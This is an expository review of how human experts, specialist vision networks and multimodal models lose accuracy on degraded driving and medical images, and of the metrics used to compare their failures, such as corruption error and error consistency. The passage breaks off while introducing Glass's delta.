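# Multimodal models, specialist networks and human experts on the same degraded driving and medical images

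## The viewers and the degraded images they are shown

Cameras on cars and scanners in clinics often produce poor images, for example when rain lands on a lens, a street is unlit or a patient moves during a scan. People now share the work of reading these images with two kinds of AI system. A specialist network is a neural network trained for one visual task, such as finding vehicles in a video frame or picking out suspicious mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). A multimodal model, such as GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, takes images and text together and answers in text. Researchers who compare people with these systems want to know how much each viewer's accuracy falls as images get worse, and whether they fail on the same images. Shared failures make a system harder to supervise, because a driver or doctor is less likely to catch a mistake that they would also have made.

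A frame from a car's front camera at night might show one vehicle close by, with pedestrians and buses in the dark around it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows a similar scene, in which a detector found the near vehicle but missed several of the other objects. A driver in the same spot has also watched the last few seconds of traffic, and can slow down when unsure. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so a pedestrian it has missed does not appear in its output. A multimodal model's output depends on the question. Asked which objects matter for the next few seconds, it may produce a fluent paragraph about cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, including some that are not in the picture but are likely on a city street.

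Radiologists check mammograms for microcalcifications, among other things. These are tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks, and blur removes detail of that size first. A radiologist given a blurred mammogram can zoom in, compare the two breasts, look up an earlier exam or, as a last resort, order another image. A network trained on mammograms returns a probability of cancer for each breast, however poor the image. A multimodal model answers a question such as "Is there a suspicious lesion?" It can reply that the image is too poor to judge, but whether it does has to be tested.

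### How the two kinds of model differ

Specialist networks usually learn from a narrow collection of images labelled for the task. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, trained and tested theirs on 229,426 screening exams from one institution. Multimodal models learn from enormous and largely unfiltered collections of pictures and text from the web, so it is hard to say which images are unfamiliar to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web collections contain many images with blur, noise and compression damage, so a model that handles a blurred test image well may simply have been trained on many like it. They therefore built six deliberately unusual distortions, including stickers scattered over the object and a mosaic made of other pictures.

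A specialist network can also be trained on degraded images. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, compares a detector trained on clear scenes with detectors trained on each density of fog, and Makino and colleagues trained a second set of networks on blurred mammograms. A reader therefore has to check whether the specialist network in a comparison was trained on clear or degraded images.

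The viewers also differ in their outputs. Researchers can score a detector's boxes and a classifier's probabilities directly against labels, but they have to convert text into a comparable form first. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, asked ten multimodal models to write the position and size of every object as numbers in a fixed format, then extracted the boxes from the replies. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, reduced the task to a yes-or-no question, which a classifier, a multimodal model and a radiologist can all answer. Either choice can favour one kind of viewer, because writing coordinates is an unnatural task for a language model and a yes-or-no question excludes anything else the radiologist might have added.

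A multimodal model's input includes the wording of the question as well as the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, a set of driving questions. Many of them identify an object by the camera that recorded it and its coordinates in the frame, and a model can sometimes guess from those alone that the object is a car going straight ahead. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question ("what are the important objects in the snowy day"), many of the models' answers changed. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) worded each medical question in three ways, to demand a bare label, leave the answer open or ask for step-by-step reasoning. The wording affected how often a model flagged a bad image. Specialist networks are not given a question,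 so wording cannot affect their answers. To find out how much of a multimodal model's answer came from the text, researchers ask the same question with the image removed or blacked out. Lotfinia and colleagues also included two language models that received no images.

Model names in this literature can be misleading. "Vision-language model" often means a multimodal model, but it also covers systems like CLIP, which score how well an image matches each of several captions without generating text. BiomedCLIP, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues tested, is a medical version of CLIP. It gives probabilities for categories fixed in advance, so it cannot flag problems with the image. The two models that Xie and colleagues label "specialist" are multimodal models with extra training on driving data, and they answer in text as other multimodal models do.

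### Corruptions and their severity

A corruption is a degradation of an image that nobody designed to fool a model. The 15 in DriveBench include weather and lighting, dirt or water on the lens, sensor failures, motion blur, and errors in sending or compressing the video. Each is a set procedure for altering an image. For darkness, software lowers the brightness of a clear frame and adds two kinds of random noise, one imitating the uneven arrival of light and the other the sensor's own noise. For fog, it blends in a cloudy random pattern. For a camera crash, it replaces the whole view with black, so the term "corruption" covers everything from slight degradation to the total loss of a camera.

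The corruptions applied to medical images depend on the machine that makes the image. For example, *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) simulates defocus blur in retinal photographs and motion blur in chest X-rays. Cheng and colleagues used noise, patient motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation.

Two other ways of altering a scan are similar to degrading it but should be treated separately. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, filled in the lesion so that the tissue appeared normal. Both methods remove the evidence in one place and leave the rest of the image sharp. Erasing a lesion also changes the right answer from "present" to "absent", whereas blur or noise makes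 the patient's true condition harder to see without changing it. Gurram and colleagues also included 170 degraded copies, for which the right answer was to ask for a better image.

Severity is how strongly a corruption is applied, and it means little until a study defines the scale. Many studies use numbered levels. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) shows one holiday photograph at five levels of defocus blur, with Claude's answer and confidence at each. Others use physical units. Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms at nine severities, each expressed as a wavelength in millimetres on the breast, so a radiologist can tell what size of detail has been lost. Cheng and colleagues use only two grades, calling an artefact weak if the scan can still be interpreted and strong if the scan cannot be classified reliably.

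Level 3 of one corruption can be more severe than level 3 of another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) argues that such numbers are arbitrary, and places 65 combinations of distortion and level on a single scale according to how far people's accuracy falls. This scale is better for comparing the errors of people and models at matched difficulty. It is less useful for deciding whether people or models lose more accuracy, because the human loss at each point is fixed by definition. Judging severity by eye is also unreliable. In *DistortBench* (2026), both people and models were worse at naming a distortion's level than its type.

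### Simulated and natural degradation

The great advantage of simulation is that every degraded image has a clean version with the same scene or patient and the same correct answer. Any change in a viewer's answers therefore comes from the corruption, or from chance if the viewer is inconsistent. Naturally degraded images seldom have a clean version. Cheng and colleagues also used real retinal photographs of good, poor and ungradable quality, but they selected these by quality and diagnosis, without a clean copy of each poor photograph, so a drop in accuracy between the groups could partly reflect harder cases.

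Simulated degradation lacks the complexity of real conditions. Real artefacts tend to occur together, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and a fog layer added to a clear photograph may not look like fog to anyone. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) addresses this concern with a blind test of simulated fog, based on 20 road images, with 22 people who had no special training. Zhou and colleagues used a collection that includes both road scenes with natural bad conditions, such as rain, and scenes that its makers degraded by hand.

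Makino and colleagues defend artificial damage on the grounds that, for understanding what a viewer relies on, knowing exactly what information the corruption removed matters more than making the image look realistic. This seems right for that purpose, but a hospital that wants to know whether a network will work with its own ageing scanner needs images from that scanner.

### What has to match besides the image

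If people and a detector see different foggy frames, a gap between their scores may come from the frames, and nobody can tell whether they fail on the same images. Both need to see the same images, with the same corruption, severity and random noise pattern.

Testing people on every degraded version of an image is harder than testing networks. A network keeps no memory of the last image, so Makino and colleagues could run every network on all 720 exams at all nine severities. A radiologist who has seen a sharp version of an exam will remember it when it comes back blurred, so each of the ten radiologists read each exam once, at a severity chosen at random. Ten readings per exam are too few to cover nine severities properly, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing readings. In DriveBench, the people saw only 15 of the 200 frames.

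The choice of images can also bias the results. Xie and colleagues favoured frames that GPT-4o could interpret correctly when clear. This is a sensible way to exclude unanswerable questions, but it means that one of the models being tested influenced which images were used.

The task has to match as well, and studies slip here in several ways:

- **The question and its scoring.** The people in DriveBench only picked an option, while the models also had to explain themselves. Under the scoring rules for multiple-choice answers, half of the 100 points go to the explanation, so a person who is right and writes nothing can get at most 50. Xie and colleagues saw the problem and also reported plain accuracy.
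- **The answer options.** Guessing succeeds a third of the time with three options and a quarter of the time with four. It also matters who may decline. Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers when measuring accuracy, a penalty that a classifier with only two outputs can never incur.
- **Resolution.** Zhou and colleagues shrank each frame to fit within 800 by 600 pixels for the multimodal models and drew ruler marks along two edges, which helped the models a good deal. The detectors apparently had no such marks. Shrinking an image also destroys detail, so it is a small corruption in its own right.
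- **Viewing time.** Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds to view each picture and another 2 to choose among 16 icons. That is not absurd for a driver's glance, but no radiologist works that way.
- **Earlier frames or scans.** A single frame rarely shows whether a car is turning. Xie and colleagues dropped questions that depended heavily on what came before. The alternative is to give every viewer the earlier images.
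- **Clinical history.** *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, a systematic review, includes a study in which the same model did better with the clinical context than without it. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, physicians gained more than the models did when an image joined the written case. A detailed case history can thus hide how little a model gets from the picture.

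### Who has been tested on what

No published study appears to have shown people, a specialist network and a multimodal model the same driving or medical images at graded levels of blur, noise, fog or darkness. Li and colleagues came closest in design. They tested all three kinds of viewer on the same corrupted pictures, but the pictures were of everyday objects, the people were students, and the multimodal models were tested on only a subset. For medical scans, the closest study is by Lotfinia and colleagues, whose radiologists read the same X-rays as the models, including some with a region blacked out. In place of a specialist network, they used a simple classifier on top of a general X-ray model.

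| Study | People | Specialist networks | Multimodal models | Images | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 19 students | 58 image classifiers | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Everyday objects | Six artificial distortions, five levels |
| Xu and colleagues | Four per condition | Image classifiers of two designs | "Vision-language models" | Everyday objects | Simulated, 65 conditions |
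| Xie and colleagues | Yes, number not given | None | 12 | Road scenes | 15 simulated corruptions |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Two detectors | Ten | Road scenes | Natural and handmade |
| Makino and colleagues | Ten radiologists | Two designs, five networks each | None | Mammograms | Blur, nine severities |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | Three radiologists | One classifier | Five | Chest X-rays | Regions blacked out, images swapped or removed |
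| Cheng and colleagues | None | None | Four, plus BiomedCLIP | Brain, chest and retinal images | Simulated, weak and strong; natural for retinal photographs |
| Gurram and colleagues | Four physicians, on edited images | None | Nine commercial, plus their own | Five types of scan | Lesions erased; 170 degraded copies |

For driving, Xie and colleagues compare people with multimodal models, and Zhou and colleagues compare multimodal models with detectors, but the two studies can't be combined to compare all three. They use different frames and different tasks. Xie and colleagues mostly ask what a given vehicle is doing or what the car should do next, while Zhou and colleagues ask where every object is. The models also differ, with GPT-4o the strongest commercial model in the first study and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 included in the second. Xie and colleagues collected no demographic data on their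 human participants, and it is unclear whether they drove.

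## Measuring how much each viewer loses

Researchers calculate a loss of accuracy in several ways, and which viewer appears to cope better can depend on the method. In a hypothetical test, a driver and a multimodal model answer the same four-option questions about road scenes. The driver is right 90% of the time on clear images and 70% in fog, while the model is right 30% of the time on clear images and 29% in fog.

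| Measure | Formula | Driver | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | clean accuracy − degraded accuracy | 20 points | 1 point |
| Relative drop | (clean − degraded) ÷ clean | 22% | 3% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy retained | (degraded − chance) ÷ (clean − chance) | 69% | 80% |
| Corruption error, with the driver as baseline | viewer's error rate in fog ÷ baseline's error rate in fog | 100% | 237% |
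| Relative corruption error, same baseline | viewer's rise in error ÷ baseline's rise in error | 100% | 5% |

The first three measures all favour the model, although the driver is right in fog more than twice as often. The model had little accuracy to lose because it began only five points above the 25% that guessing would score. The third measure allows for this by subtracting the guessing rate, but dividing by the remaining five points makes it unstable. On a test of 200 questions, two more wrong answers would cut the model's share from 80% to 60%.

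A relative drop can also make a severe loss look mild, because it ignores the score a model would get by guessing. Cheng and colleagues, who report losses as relative drops, added weak noise to chest X-rays and found that BiomedCLIP's accuracy at telling normal from diseased scans fell from 76% to 46.6%, a relative drop of 38.5%. Half of the scans were normal, so the model's accuracy had fallen slightly below the 50% that guessing would have scored.

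Corruption error comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They introduced it with ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday photographs with 15 corruptions at five severities each. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates (E) over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet (A), an image classifier from 2012:

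CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Dividing by the baseline's error accounts for some corruptions, such as fog, being harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions. Any baseline will do, so the table uses the driver as its baseline.

Corruption error counts all mistakes on degraded images, not just the accuracy lost to degradation, so it puts the driver far ahead. A network can therefore improve its mean corruption error (mCE) just by getting better at clear images. The relative version first subtracts each viewer's error on clear images, and it can give a different result. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has an mCE of 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, yet the relative version shows no real improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

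Low starting points also complicate tests of real multimodal models. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 95 degraded versions of each picture. Emu3-Chat, the least accurate on clean images at 35.2%, lost 4.1 points, while Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate at 66.7%, lost 11.5. Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models lose more because they depend on fine detail, which blur destroys. That may be true, but weaker models also had less accuracy to lose. If every question had four options, Qwen2.5-VL would have kept more of its above-chance accuracy than Emu3-Chat, about 72% compared with about 60%.

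### Why chance is often the wrong floor

Since a question's wording alone can lift a multimodal model above chance, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, ask every question again with the image removed. They call the difference between clean and no-image accuracy the visual gain, and divide the drop by it:

share of visual gain lost = (clean − degraded) ÷ (clean − no-image)

Their own name for this is relative corruption error, but it is a different quantity from the one in the table above.

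One of their results shows how much the choice of floor matters. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options, the model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean images and 24.4% with no images, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The worst corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points, to 24.1%, slightly below its score with no images. The model therefore kept about two-thirds of its ability if the floor is chance, but none if the floor is the no-image score.

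The same could be true of the hypothetical model in the fog. If it scored 29% with no image, fog would have removed everything it got from the picture, and its apparently impressive 80% would mean nothing. Anyone reporting a drop should therefore also report the accuracy on degraded images and the no-image score. For driving, the no-image score can come from the blacked-out frames in DriveBench.

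Specialist networks can also score points without using the image, by giving a constant answer such as "no cancer" for every mammogram. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) test networks that estimate motion and depth from video in *RobustSpring*. They note that a network with a constant output is perfectly stable but useless, so they score stability separately from accuracy, as the distance between a network's outputs on the clean and degraded versions of a frame.

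A drop in accuracy is also a net figure, because corrupting an image changes some answers from wrong to right. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, Saxena and colleagues found that their strongest corruptions turned 6.3% of answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. Small gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that a corruption helped. In tests by Sui and colleagues, mild spatter on the image raised one model's accuracy from 56.0% to 56.7%, but the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

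### How researchers set the severity

Most researchers set severity by choosing software settings. Saxena and colleagues, for example, multiply brightness by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, and set JPEG quality to 80, 50 or 20. These settings are easy to reproduce, but they are no more comparable across corruptions than numbered levels. Hu, Salay and colleagues note in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) that the same setting can even have opposite effects on two images. Extra brightness hides objects in a bright picture but reveals them in a dark one.

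An alternative is to measure how much each degraded image differs from its clean version. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses it to match the average SSIM of new corruptions, level by level, to that of their equivalents in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), researchers did a similar calibration before testing any model. They checked 500 images per dataset, required every level to be worse than the last, and aimed for an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at the highest level. Even so, they concluded that the same level was not equally difficult across types of corruption.

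One reason is that SSIM does not match human perception. Noise lowers the score more than blur of similar visible strength does. Oei and colleagues therefore aimed for an SSIM of about 0.7 for most corruptions but about 0.2 for noise, since noise looked as strong as the other corruptions only at that lower value. They checked these choices in a small study of human perception.

Researchers can also set severity by how well people perform on the degraded images. Xu and colleagues rank corruptions by how much they reduce human accuracy, while Hu and colleagues look for the point where accuracy starts to fall.

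### "If a human can see it, so should your system"

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a reliability test for vision software in cars and other safety-critical systems. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the software's either.

Finding out which changes leave people unaffected required a common scale. Visual change was measured as 1 − VIF, where visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information in the original image survives. A score of 0 means no visible harm, and 1 means that nothing useful is left. About 2,000 online workers then saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. The experiment tested eight corruptions, including defocus blur, noise, frost and JPEG compression, using 1,000 pairs of clean and degraded images for each corruption. Five people judged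 every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and found the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. Everything up to that point is the human-tolerated range. It ended at 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for noise and 0.84 for frost, so people could still recognise cars in very poor pictures. For random colour changes, it ended at 0.48.

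Within this range, the machine has to meet two requirements:

- Preserving correctness means that its accuracy on degraded images is at least as high as its own accuracy on clean ones.
- Preserving predictions means that it gives the degraded image the same label as the original, at least as often as it does when the change is barely visible. This check needs no correct labels, so engineers can run it on unlabelled images from the road.

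A machine can preserve correctness without preserving predictions. In a small worked example, ResNet-50 labelled a third of the clean images and a third of the brightened ones correctly, so it preserved correctness. But it did not preserve predictions, because it changed its label for one of the six brightened images and for none of the three that were barely altered.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many of the shortfalls were small. Under noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. The largest was on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, where one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. These accuracies count missed cars and false alarms together, so if few of the test images contained cars, a classifier could have missed many of the cars and still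 scored above 99%.

The test also found weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. One classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving images the same labels after compression as before. ImageNet-C's five levels of noise, defocus blur and frost don't cover the full range that people tolerate, so a model can score well without being tested on all of it.

Like the absolute drop, the correctness requirement compares a machine with itself, so a model that scored 30% on clear roads and 30% in fog would pass. The range also depends on how much human data the researchers collect. With fewer participants, a real fall in human accuracy becomes statistically significant only at heavier degradation, which widens the range and makes the test harder for the machine.

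A follow-up compares people and networks along the whole scale and so avoids the first problem. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions, this time with 16 categories of object. They plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for 21 networks, then calculated:

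human-relative index = 1 − (average human lead ÷ average human accuracy)

The score counts people's lead over the network only where people are more accurate, and a score of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people across the whole range. If the hypothetical driver and model both declined in a straight line, the model would score about 0.37, which describes it more fairly than a one-point drop. No network matched people across the whole range, and the gaps were widest for blur.

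### Which distortions harm multimodal models most

The classifiers in these studies choose from a fixed list of labels. Saxena and colleagues put similar questions to multimodal models. They used 49 types of distortion, 42 of them at low, medium and high severity and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 degraded settings. They tested 11 openly available models on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and kept the wording of each question the same throughout. Their main results cover the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* extends the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

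Upsampling, which enlarges an image by filling in new pixels between the old ones, caused the largest losses on MMBench. At high severity it lowered the nine models' scores by 26 to 34 points. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were seen through moving water, lowered them by 23 to 29 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points on average. None of the five weather effects (fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter) was among any model's five worst corruptions at high severity.

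Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a distortion looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. In their main example, darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while a light "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered them by 8.1. For the Qwen models, glass blur did less harm as it got stronger, with losses of 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. Most of these models cut an image into small square patches, and the researchers suggest that distortions that rearrange detail within a patch may disrupt the models more than a change in brightness does.

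The evidence is stronger for comparisons between types of distortion than for comparisons between severities of one type. On MMBench, a more severe version of the same distortion usually did more harm. Severity and harm had an average rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up in severity did more damage. Losses of more than ten points made up 2 of 378 results at low severity and 38 of 378 at high severity. On MMMU-Pro the correlation was only 0.34, and in 56% of the sequences at least one step up in severity did less harm. But the models got little from the images in that test, and the count includes reversals of any size, so a difference of one or two questions could produce many of them.

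A more serious limitation is that no people took the test. Saxena and colleagues ordered the severities themselves, by appearance. The models' losses do not follow that order, but people might also have got the glass-blurred questions wrong. Some of the on-off changes could also alter the right answer. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1, but these changes also alter the answers to questions such as what is above the table or what colour a car is. These results therefore do not show that the failures are specific to machines.

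The upsampling finding still matters for studies that resize their images first, as Zhou and colleagues did. In such studies, some of the loss attributed to fog or darkness could come from the resizing.

### When people differ, or machines see more

A standard based on human performance depends on which people are tested. Hu and colleagues averaged over online workers who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. An average can stay level after some individuals have begun to fail, and a threshold for spotting cars doesn't show how much blur a radiologist can tolerate in a mammogram. Even for the same task, thresholds differ between sets of images. People tolerated JPEG compression up to 0.94 on ordinary photographs but only 0.60 on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that each combination of task, image type and corruption needs its own human data.

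Disagreement between people also affects the second requirement. Since nobody saw both versions of a picture, the "human" rate of keeping the same answer comes from comparing one group's answers with another's. Some of the measured change is therefore disagreement between people, which would occur even with identical pictures. This probably helps explain why every network Shen and colleagues tested was more consistent than people when the noise was slight. A network gives identical images identical labels, an advantage that has little to do with how well it sees.

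The standard can still be useful, but researchers should report the spread between individuals and test people who do the job in question. For a driving system, that means licensed drivers given a realistic amount of time to look.

The other objection is that a machine might properly use detail that people cannot see. The rule allows this outside the range of degradation that people tolerate, because it sets a minimum and does not require machines to fail where people do. There is good evidence that machines have this ability. Under very heavy noise, where visual change exceeded 0.85, the three best networks in the study by Shen and colleagues recognised objects more accurately than people did. The networks also coped better with one kind of heavy noise than with another, a difference that human data alone would not have revealed because both kinds affected people equally.

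Within the range, the objection is stronger. Suppose a network reads clean scans with 95% accuracy, partly by using a fine texture that no radiologist can see. Slight blur removes the texture and the network's accuracy falls to 90%, while radiologists score 85% on both clean and blurred scans. The network fails the correctness requirement even though it is more accurate than the radiologists on every set of images. Here the rule penalises a useful skill, and accuracy on the degraded images is a better guide to which viewer to trust.

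Networks can use image detail that people cannot see, but that detail may not be a proper basis for a decision. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On chest X-rays the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random patient from a given racial group above a random patient from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.) They still scored 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy X-rays and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, and did well on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable.

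A network trained to find disease could use the same information as a shortcut, and its accuracy might then hold up well under blur for a clinically unacceptable reason. Researchers cannot tell from a small drop in accuracy whether the surviving detail is a sign of disease or a clue to who the patient is. To find out, they would have to check the errors separately for each group of patients, on both degraded and clean images.

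## Measuring whether viewers fail on the same images

Two viewers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose a driver and a multimodal model each identify the nearest vehicle correctly in 80 of 100 foggy road images. They might both be wrong on the same 20 images, in which case the driver could correct none of the model's mistakes, or they might have no mistakes in common, in which case the driver could correct them all. Their accuracy, and every measure of loss calculated from it, would be the same in both cases.

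A model's error is a shared failure if people looking at the same degraded image also get it wrong, and a machine-specific failure if they get it right. Researchers need each viewer's answer to each image to distinguish the two. But a simple count of shared failures can be misleading, because two viewers who make many mistakes will share some of them by chance.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to allow for this. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two viewers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ made their mistakes independently, both would be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives the agreement to expect by chance:

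expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be. The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists and doctors have long used to compare two people's ratings:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the viewers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance. A negative kappa means they tend to fail on different images.

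Suppose the driver is right on 80 of the 100 images, the model is right on 60, and they are both right or both wrong on 70.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 55 |
| Only the driver right | 32 | 25 |
| Only the model right | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 15 |

The agreement expected by chance is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. Both viewers are wrong on 15% of the images, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. The driver shares 15 of the model's 40 errors, and the other 25 are machine-specific.

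Kappa could not have exceeded about 0.55 here, because the model makes 20 more errors than the driver, and so at least 20 of its errors must fall on images that the driver got right. A wider gap in accuracy lowers the limit further. If a person is right on 60 images and a network on only 10, kappa can't exceed 0.14, even if the network fails on every image that the person fails on. Kappa can therefore be low even when two viewers share many failures, and it is hard to interpret without both accuracies and, preferably, the four counts in the table.

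*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of kappa, in which one viewer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals that fraction, so a kappa of 0.32 corresponds to copying about a third of the results. If their accuracies differ, the fraction depends on who copies from whom. In the example, the model would have to copy 44% of the driver's results, or the driver 29% of the model's. The direction of copying stops mattering if people are right on exactly half the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend designing experiments that way where possible.

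In the original experiments, people's errors had little in common with those of the networks of the time. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. In one test, which used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and the widely used network ResNet-50. The networks agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system, but it was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was.

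### When there are few errors

Kappa becomes unreliable when viewers make few mistakes. If two viewers each get 5 of 100 images wrong, kappa is 0.16 when they share one error and 0.37 when they share two, so a single image more than doubles it. If only one viewer makes errors, kappa is zero regardless of how many, and if neither makes any, it is undefined.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in kappa by bootstrapping. Thousands of times, they draw a random sample of the tested images, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa to see how much it varies. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, about as large as the difference between human-human and human-machine consistency in earlier work. They advise collecting at least 1,000 answers per viewer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

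They also reanalysed an influential comparison of 52 models with people. They again found that people agree with each other more than models agree with people, but the ranking of the models was much less certain because every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

These numbers are hard to reach in driving and medicine. In DriveBench, people answered questions about only 15 frames, far too few for a useful kappa. Radiologists' time is expensive, and on clear scans they may make too few errors to compare. Degrading the images helps because it produces more errors.

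### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers were given. If a driver and a model both fail to recognise a cyclist in fog, kappa is the same whether both say "pedestrian" or the driver says "pedestrian" and the model says "traffic cone". Xu, Bikakis and colleagues therefore proposed misclassification agreement in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024). They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

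The calculation uses only the images that both viewers get wrong:

misclassification agreement = (share with the same wrong answer − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

The chance term depends on how often each viewer gives each answer. Suppose that on the 15 shared errors in the earlier example, each viewer answers "car" six times, "truck" six times and "bus" three times. By chance they would match on 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of the images. If they actually match on nine of the 15, or 60%, misclassification agreement is (0.60 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64, or about 0.38.

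The measure uses even fewer images than error consistency does. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because two viewers who are both wrong must have given the same answer. This rules it out for many medical tests, including the chest X-ray questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used.

The same paper proposes a looser comparison for when the viewers saw different images. For each true category, it compares how each viewer's errors are spread over the wrong answers. If both viewers usually label a misidentified bus as a truck, they score as similar. Researchers can calculate this from published tables of how often each category received each label, but it can't show whether viewers fail on the same images, because two viewers can confuse buses with trucks equally often on entirely different images.

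### The human ceiling

People don't all fail on exactly the same images, so we shouldn't expect a kappa of 1 between a person and a model. The usual standard is the average kappa between pairs of people, known as the human ceiling. To calculate it, researchers need at least two people's answers to every degraded image.

Agreement can vary widely from one pair of people to another. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, reanalysed the answers of ten people who had each named objects from black silhouettes. Kappa averaged 0.49 across pairs but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. If the study had used only two people, its estimate of the ceiling could have fallen almost anywhere in that range.

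The name is also slightly misleading, because a model can exceed the ceiling. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest consistency with people that any set of answers could achieve on a standard collection of degraded images. That maximum was 0.67, while the average between two people was 0.43. Each person makes some mistakes that nobody else makes, so a hypothetical viewer that is right exactly where most people are right agrees with individuals more than they agree with each other.

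### Comparing errors at matched difficulty

Consistency also depends on how difficult the images are. Viewers make too few errors to compare if the images are too easy, and everyone guesses if they are impossible. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore measures the severity of the changes on a human scale. Xu and colleagues used public data in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They took 14 sets of altered pictures, covering noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and several stranger changes.

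To put all the conditions on one scale, they calculated Glass's delta (Δ), a standard measure of how far a group has moved from a reference group:

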